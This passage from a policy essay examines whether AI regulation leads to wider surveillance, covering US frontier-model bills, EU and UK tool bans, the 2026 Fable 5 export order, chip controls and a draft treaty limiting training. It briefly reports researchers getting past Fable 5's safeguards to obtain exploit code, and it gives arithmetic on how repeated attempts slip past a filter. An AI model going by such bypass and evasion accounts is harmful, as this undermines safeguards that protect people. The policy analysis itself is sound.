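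MacCarthy's own argument includes several of the steps that critics predict. He says that compulsory tests are ineffective unless the government bans the models that fail. The ban then requires some way to restrict access to the files, and dealing with hosts outside American jurisdiction requires an agreement with China. His proposals involve companies and governments and do not extend to home computers, but they show how a testing rule can create a need for stronger powers.

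Which side is right depends on the harm. Some American officials worry that Chinese models may contain hidden backdoors and that businesses will come to rely on these models. Those harms would fall on companies with lawyers and auditors, so a ban enforced through cloud providers and large firms would prevent most of them, and the third premise fails in these cases. MacCarthy's argument also works well for fraud and sexual deepfakes, where deterring each user spares some victims.

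Peng's case is strongest for the dangers cited most often in calls for a ban. MacCarthy himself describes a test in which a researcher asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. Having to find a torrent would not deter someone with that aim, and a smaller model would run on a laptop without a cloud provider. The comparison with guns is also weaker here, because confiscating a gun leaves one fewer in circulation, while anyone who still has a copy of a model can make more.

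Altered versions of a model complicate even a ban on business use. Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban on Chinese models would treat an American company that runs one on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Exempting derivatives would let anyone escape the ban by fine-tuning a model slightly, but including them would require someone to trace the origins of models that businesses have merged and renamed. He would rather punish conduct, such as using fraudulent accounts to copy a hosted model, than prohibit a type of software. That would deal with theft, but a government worried about pandemics needs to act before a crime occurs.

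### What the bills in Congress would do

Only one American proposal has directly targeted people who import Chinese models. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would have banned importing AI technology developed in China, and critics pointed out that someone could have gone to prison for downloading a model. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows no progress on the bill in its first year.

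The three main bills under discussion in December 2026 deal with the developers of frontier models instead. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), a comparison by the AI policy publication Transformer.

**The FRONTIER Act** began as part of a 269-page draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on July 23, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The original version required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* analyses the earlier draft, which also required a large developer to publish a plan for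 handling catastrophic risks, protecting its weights and deciding when to deploy a model. A company could meet these requirements and then publish the weights. Transformer reports that Trahan's revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend largely on how the regulator used its power to block a model.

**The MONITOR Act** is stricter because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement makes it the closest of the three to a licence for publishing weights and the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

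**The SAFE AI Act** is a proposal by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, lists safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Transformer adds that government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and that the government could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months.

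This monitoring would be intrusive, but it would cover only a few companies. The duties described in these accounts fall on developers, and none would require internet providers to filter traffic or computer makers to block models. The emergency power is more concerning, because once a model's weights are public, an order to the developer achieves little unless it also binds the sites and cloud companies that host copies. If Congress wrote the power broadly enough to cover "stopping" a published model anywhere, it could become the legal basis for the controls that critics fear.

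Liability for altered versions is also hard to assign. Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If someone removed a published model's safeguards and told it to attack a hospital, the developer might not be liable, because that person intended the attack. If the altered model attacked the hospital without being told to, a court would have to decide whether the original developer should pay for behaviour that someone else's training may have caused.

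The draft behind the FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification", according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Lori Trahan's office. The draft partly mirrors California's 2025 law on frontier models, which uses similar wording to make large developers report on their own updated models. Such a duty would not cover a hobbyist who alters a downloaded copy.

Under an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, a developer would have kept some responsibility for a fine-tuned version of its model unless somebody else had spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. Almost no hobbyist spends that much, so publishing a very capable model would have carried a large legal risk. Liability of this kind can discourage publication without a ban or any control over users. Early versions of the bill also required developers to be able to shut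 down their models. Legislators narrowed this requirement to copies that the developer controls after critics said that nobody could comply for published weights. They reduced a duty that could not be enforced, which is the opposite of what the fourth premise predicts.

Developers are also trying to shape the federal rules. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a launch if the model might kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*,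 reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on another bill that would have let the government block launches and would also have overridden state AI laws.

### Bans on supply and possession in Europe

The European Union and Britain have banned some AI tools outright, but only those with a specific harmful use. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, began to apply on December 2, 2026. The ban amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and also covers AI-generated images of child abuse. The Act's prohibitions apply to those who supply AI systems or use them professionally, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act leaves private use of such a model at home to national criminal law.

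Britain has gone further by making it a crime to possess programs or files made or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse. The offence, which the government proposed in its Crime and Policing Bill of 2025, also covers making or supplying such tools and carries up to five years in prison. Many of these files are small add-ons like the ones Civitai banned.

The police can enforce this without a machine that recognises forbidden weights, because the offence depends on what the model is for. A file's name, its training images and messages between the people who shared it can all be evidence. The same approach would not work for GLM-5.3, which Zhipu built for general use. Banning possession of any model that someone could misuse would criminalise the many people who had downloaded one for ordinary work.

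Parliament widened British law on child sexual abuse images in steps, banning making and distributing them in 1978, possessing them in 1988 and making realistic computer-generated versions in 1994, before it turned to the models. The police still enforce the law mainly by investigating suspects and searching their devices, even though this widening looks like a slippery slope. The 2025 bill did include one measure that was more intrusive, which let border officers make a traveller unlock a phone if they reasonably suspected that the person posed a sexual risk to children.

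Efforts to find abuse images have also led to proposals for checking everybody's files. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service, then dropped the plan the following year after privacy experts objected. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Member states' governments removed compulsory scanning from their version in November 2025. MacCarthy is right that a ban on these images is worth having even though many people evade it, but the ban led to both of these serious attempts at mass scanning. A ban on possessing dangerous models would probably prompt similar proposals, and scanning would be harder because an altered model is much more difficult to recognise than a known photograph.

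## Restricting who may use a hosted model: the Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and within hours Americans had also lost access. This happened even though the models were hosted, which should make a narrow rule easiest to enforce because the provider can refuse any customer.

### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations that defend software and networks. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that government officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

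Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On the afternoon of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. That evening Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

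Lutnick said the reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, added that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company had refused. Rozenshtein (2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's very different one in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

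In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and the flaws it had revealed were minor and already known. The company argued that nobody could release a new model if the government recalled every model with such a weakness. It supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but wants a law to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

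Anthropic's later tests support its view of the bypass. Every model it tried could write the same attack code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. A foreign spy could have downloaded Kimi, so the order did not block access to anything in Amazon's report. Officials may have worried more about what the next bypass would reveal, which is a reasonable concern about a model with Mythos 5's underlying abilities.

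More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts quickly asked the government to lift the restrictions. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and extended this permission to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

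The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic made three commitments in exchange. It would search for security risks and fix them, tell the government about malicious activity, and help to write standards for later models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and an older Claude model then answers them.

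### Why a rule about foreigners reached Americans

American export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any organisation not incorporated in the United States. An IP address or a payment card doesn't show whether a customer is a foreign person. Blocking foreign locations would have dealt with part of the order, which covered exports to any country, but it would have missed an Indian student in Boston and anyone abroad with a VPN. Asking customers to state their nationality would not have stopped those who lied.

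To obey the order and keep the models running, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or permanent residence from every user in the United States. Americans would have had to provide it too, because the company couldn't exempt them until it knew they were American. A driving licence would not have been enough, since many foreigners have one, and neither would a birth certificate, which has no photograph. Most people would have had to show a passport or residence card and a picture of their face, and Anthropic would have had to repeat the check now and then to catch borrowed accounts.

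Businesses would have had a harder job, because the letter to Anthropic would have made them check their own workers' nationality. Many build Claude into their own software, so an employee may use the model without logging in to an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool that sent requests to the models and work out which foreign employees and contractors could reach it.

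The rule would also have excluded some of the people best able to fix the problem. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. The rule exempts those who have become citizens or permanent residents, so the paper overstates the effect when it concludes that such a ban locks out most of the engineers. Still, Anthropic evidently needed its foreign staff who were not exempt, and Lutnick exempted them two weeks later.

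A new Anthropic privacy policy took effect on July 8, a week after Fable 5 came back. According to the text captured by ConductAtlas, Anthropic may "in certain circumstances" ask users to verify their age or identity. Depending on the method, it may collect an image of a government-issued document, a photo or video of the user and measurements of the user's face. But Anthropic published the policy on June 8, four days before the order, and the clause doesn't mention citizenship. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the change to consumer accounts, leaving out businesses and developers.

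The clause is therefore not evidence that the order led to identity checks. But it could make a later nationality rule easier to impose, because a company that already collects passports for another purpose can read the nationality on them.

### What other rules require a provider to monitor

A government could instead restrict what people do with a hosted model, or require the provider to cut off accounts with suspicious activity. Each kind of rule requires different information.

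| Rule based on | What the provider must check | Who bears most of the burden | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Proof of status, matched to a face | Every user | Borrowed or purchased accounts |
| Approved organisations | A list, plus each organisation's control of its logins | Everyone left off the list | Stolen logins |
| Use | The content of each request and answer | People whose lawful work looks dangerous | Rewording a request or splitting it up |
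| Account behaviour | Stored requests over days or weeks | Customers with confidential data | Many separate accounts |

Fable 5's filters enforce a rule about how the model may be used. They are smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. They can do this without identifying the user, and a filter that judges one request at a time needn't store it afterwards. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Much of this overblocking affects programmers who repair software, because their requests can look like an attacker's.

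An attacker can also keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The provider can easily notice a hundred slight variations of the same forbidden request, but only if it has kept them.

This is why Anthropic required requests and answers for both models to be stored for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that spying and extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests. The requirement took effect on June 9, three days before the government's order, so the order didn't cause it. Consumer accounts' data was already stored, so the change affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small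 group of approved reviewers can read them in cases such as an automated warning, and each time is logged.

Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses with sensitive data objected, and that Anthropic began to relax the requirement in September. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026), 30 days remained the default in November. Eligible customers could temporarily avoid storage while Anthropic introduced a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. The filters still examine every request. The provider evidently doesn't have to hold all the data itself to monitor behaviour, though leaving the data with the customer is a poor choice when the customer is the attacker.

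Rules about behaviour can lead back to identity checks. If Anthropic bans an attacker's account, the attacker can open another, or spread the requests over fifty accounts so that none looks unusual. The provider then has a reason to find out which accounts belong to the same person. A payment card or phone number may be enough for most customers, and the provider doesn't need to know anyone's nationality. It could sensibly require identity documents only from people who want the most dangerous abilities.

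### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order also relied on a doubtful reading of export law. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately, without public consultation, that it now needs a licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

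Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers the letter cited. The first, in the 2018 export statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second comes from a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for barring Canadians.

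A harder problem is that nothing obvious leaves the country when a person in Toronto sends a question to a server in Virginia and gets an answer, because the weights stay on the server. Export law does treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". A foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights may well receive technology in this sense, but an ordinary user never sees them. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

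The government's best reply is probably that a foreign company can use a model's answers to train a rival, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model's answers to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. A skilled person can work backwards from object code towards the source code, yet the deemed-export rule leaves object code out. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code, but it does show that the rules don't treat every chance of extracting a secret as a release of the secret.

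Under another theory, which Rozenshtein suggests, a model's answer might itself be an export if it helps someone build a cyberweapon, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items. This theory would support a rule against dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreigners only if the provider's filters couldn't stop those answers.

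The critics have the better legal argument about ordinary users. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use of controlled technology under export law. The bill would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such use. In November the department addressed foreigners' remote use of chips, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by restricting shipments of the chips to overseas data centres. No court settled the question, because Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

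### Whether the episode supports the fourth premise

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the letter as the compulsory approval system that the order said it was not creating. OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 and released it to a short list of approved partners on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models". S&P Global (2026) also reports his view that other departments did not need to review the letter. Although the controls ended, the government could still impose new ones.

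That is an escalation in the government's power over AI companies. But the episode counts against the fourth premise, which concerns control over everybody's devices, networks or code. Under the order as written, the models could have stayed online only with citizenship checks on every user in the United States, and there is no public record of officials asking for them. Officials approved a list of organisations, then accepted a better filter, which based enforcement on something Anthropic could check. The filter also weakens the third premise, because a narrow remedy was available all along.

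It is only modest evidence, however. Anthropic switched the models off before anyone had a chance to evade the order, so officials never faced the open lawbreaking on which Volokh's slippery slope depends. People had evaded Anthropic's own safeguard, though, and the government responded with a much blunter rule. The government's motives are also hard to separate from its feud with Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had blacklisted the company for refusing to allow certain military and surveillance uses, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies in the same way.

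The speed of the order probably helped to defeat it. Hundreds of millions of people could lose Fable 5 overnight, and businesses complained immediately. If Lutnick had given Anthropic six months to verify its users, there would have been no sudden shutdown to protest. The company might have built the checks, and most customers might have reluctantly uploaded their passports.

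## Limiting unlicensed training

Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, but few organisations can afford to train a leading one, which takes buildings full of specialised chips. A government that wants to license such training can therefore start with chip factories and data centres, without checking ordinary users as the Fable 5 order would have required. This approach gets harder over time because developers need fewer computing operations every year to produce a model with the same abilities.

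### Why large training runs are hard to hide

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 report that recommended exempting consumer hardware, makes the basic case for controlling chips. AI developers need data, algorithms and chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so a government can find large collections of them, count them and keep them from particular buyers.

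*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a very narrow supply chain for AI chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of AI much smarter than people. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. China is building its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

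Large data centres also use a lot of electricity. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, draws 700 watts. Hundreds of thousands of these chips use as much power as a small city, and satellites can photograph the transmission lines that supply them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to be quite difficult below 100.

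### What the checks reveal about lawful users

| Tool | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | That a developer plans a large training run, and how large | Smaller runs and false reports |
| Chip sales records | Who bought data-centre chips | Resold and smuggled chips |
| Cloud identity checks | Who rents many chips, and who owns that customer | Front companies and unregulated foreign providers |
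| Location checks in chips | Roughly where each chip is | Older chips, and chips kept offline |

A compute threshold requires the least disclosure from developers. For an ordinary language model, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of weights used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer can report that figure without sharing the data, although a regulator that doubts it will want to see more.

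Requirements to keep sales records and check identities mostly cover information that sellers and banks already ask large customers for. If these requirements start at hundreds of chips, they don't affect a student who rents eight for a weekend. But the records form the kind of register that Volokh warned could help a later government enforce a harsher law.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look more distant, but can't make it look closer. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. But the same secure connection could carry an instruction to shut the chip down, and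 Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation as a possible control.

### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States doesn't license training, but its attempts to keep advanced chips from China show how people evade hardware controls and how officials respond. Smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, because the Commerce Department's old view that remote use is not an export applied to rented computing power, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

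The department's November 2026 rule narrows that exception. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed used in export rules. That is about 760 H100s, which cost roughly $24 million at 2025 prices. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

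Data centres and exporters must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. It warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese firms.

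Congress has been slower. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but remote access was still largely outside export controls when the department acted. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting is milder than a compulsory check, but a wrongly suspected customer might never learn of the report.

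The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to show whether smugglers have diverted them. The Commerce Department could choose among inspections, company statements, location signals and other methods. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections when only surprise visits would stop owners from moving chips beforehand.

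The industry disagrees about whether location signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In early December the bill was one of three chip-security measures that Congress might add to its annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed including a group of chip bills in the defence bill.

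This is an enforcement-need slope. People resold and rented chips, so officials extended a rule about sales to cover rentals, and legislators now want to track the chips themselves. So far, though, the duties have stayed within one industry, falling on companies that make, sell or operate data-centre chips. The controls also have not tightened steadily. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, notes that the Trump administration relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, while Congress was trying to tighten them.

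Chatham House argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, partly because of smuggling and more efficient algorithms. It therefore proposes further controls, including identity checks in the cloud and limits on which queries people may send to AI models and how many. The query limits would extend the controls to ordinary users of hosted models, who have nothing to do with training.

### How a compute threshold erodes

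Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that better algorithms and data make training about six times as efficient each year. If that continues, training a model to an ability that requires 10²⁶ operations today will require about 4.6 × 10²³ in three years (10²⁶ ÷ 6³).

The table converts this into a number of chips, assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, and that the run lasts 90 days. One chip then contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. The prices use MIRI's 2025 figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

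| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Power for the chips | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 23 MW | $1 billion |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 3.8 MW | $170 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | 630 kW | $28 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 100 kW | $4.7 million |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 25 | 17 kW | $780,000 |

An intelligence agency could find the data centre in the top row. After three years, the chips needed would fit in one room, and a satellite would be unlikely to spot them. Even at the low estimate, the smuggled H100s would be enough for more than 600 clusters of 150 chips.

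The forecast could easily be wrong. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold improvement a year, which would leave about 1,200 chips after three years instead of 150. Some of the improvement probably also depends on large models, since developers train small models on their answers, so a worldwide limit on large runs might slow it. But the table leaves out any increase in chip speed, so it makes enforcement look easier than it would be.

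The largest developers have already made one common threshold, 10²⁶ training operations, much less useful. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above that level. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said the threshold could fail to cover capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident in July outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

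backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon become dangerous. A reply points out that Anthropic said "most" models, so its most capable ones may have used more. Even so, a regulator that relied only on 10²⁶ would have missed important models in 2026. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would fix that for a while. On the assumptions in the table, a run of that size still takes about 3,200 chips, far more than a hobbyist could own.

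Regulators could also measure pretraining loss instead of operations. This loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before its second stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers an OpenAI proposal in which each company would promise not to train models below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor them better. More efficient training wouldn't weaken such a limit, because loss measures what the model has learned. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A regulator also can't estimate loss from a building's electricity use, so the limit requires the developer's cooperation or access to the model.

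### Training across many small sites

A developer could also hide a large run by dividing it between small clusters. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. Because the sites exchange data much less often than usual, they can work together over ordinary internet connections.

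The company Prime Intellect used a version of this in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 servers with eight H100s each took part at once, spread across three continents. By the formula above, the run took about 6 × 10²² operations. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained in a much larger run that its developers described in March 2026. That run used about 1.1 trillion tokens and took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. It was carried out over the internet, and anyone with suitable hardware could join.

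Covenant-72B used about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶ operations and was far from the frontier. But according to the table, about that much computing would be enough in three years to match what 10²⁶ operations can achieve today. Both projects relied on servers with data-centre chips, so sales records and cloud providers could still have revealed the participants. The projects differ from Howard's picture of volunteers pooling gaming computers, but they do weaken a rule that relies only on finding large buildings.

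### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the strictest detailed plan so far for controlling training. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which would rule out every leading model. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need advance approval and would have to give inspectors supervised access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ operations covers further training of existing models, because the coalition couldn't stop people from using weights that were already public.

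Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a declared, monitored facility. Owners could keep using the chips for permitted work, including running existing models. Inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and repeat some computations to check what the operators had declared. If a government suspected a hidden site in a member country, the coalition could demand access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

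Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because few individuals own that many and because smaller clusters would be very hard to find. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. That speed is 2.5 times the one in the table above and assumes less precise arithmetic. At the table's speed, reaching 10²⁴ would take about five years.

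The draft also tries to prevent distributed training. It counts separate machines as one cluster if their owners connect them to work together, and it limits the memory in an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site with that much memory could train a model with at most about 80 billion weights, just enough for Covenant-72B. Methods that use less memory would allow larger models, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

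### Limits on research

If algorithms kept improving, a limit of 16 chips would become too high. Scher and colleagues say that even a threefold improvement each year would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try, so they would restrict research instead.

The draft would restrict research that greatly improves general-purpose models or reduces the computing needed to train them, as well as work on distributed training and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Some of the restricted research could continue under supervision, but countries would have to ban funding, teaching or publishing the rest. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

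Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies. But they estimate that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and that millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A useful algorithm can be a few pages long, a far smaller file than a model's weights, so the ban would face the same problem as a ban on weights. In America it would also face a stronger constitutional objection, because a research paper is plainly speech, while courts may not regard weights as speech.

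Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) go further in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. The measures they list as ones governments might need include tracking the location of important researchers, monitoring researchers' computers, and limiting or monitoring sales of personal computers and gaming cards. They rate the technology for the last measure as "low" in readiness, meaning that it lacks even a working prototype. They hope consumer computers would be exempt, unless dangerous models had already spread or training had become very cheap.

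One alternative they discuss is to stop making new AI chips. Rival governments could confirm that factories had closed more easily than they could check what millions of chips were computing, and nobody would have to inspect customers' work. This would intrude much less on individuals, but it would be a huge loss for everyone who wants more computing power. Existing chips would also remain in use.

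### Whether the draft confirms the slope

If the aim is to prevent superintelligence for decades, MIRI's draft is strong evidence for the third premise, that no narrow remedy would be enough. Its designers want to leave home computers alone, yet they conclude that limiting large training runs requires controlling what scientists may study and publish. Howard predicted that devices would be monitored, which the draft largely avoids by restricting research instead.

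The exemption for small machines therefore depends on how well the research ban works. On the table's assumptions, an ability that needs 32,000 chips today would need only 16 after about four years if efficiency improved sixfold a year, or after seven years if it improved threefold. If the ban cut the improvement to 1.5 times a year, the same drop would take about 19 years. If the ban failed, governments would have to choose between monitoring smaller machines and accepting the danger.

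The draft would also make the limit easy to lower. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible replacement for 16. If waiting posed a security risk, the coalition's director-general could lower the limit immediately for 30 days, and the United States and China could then keep the change in force. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, so a limit of eight wouldn't affect gamers, but the same procedure could lower it again. The treaty could provide the kind of assurance Volokh recommends by setting a minimum size that only a new treaty could change.

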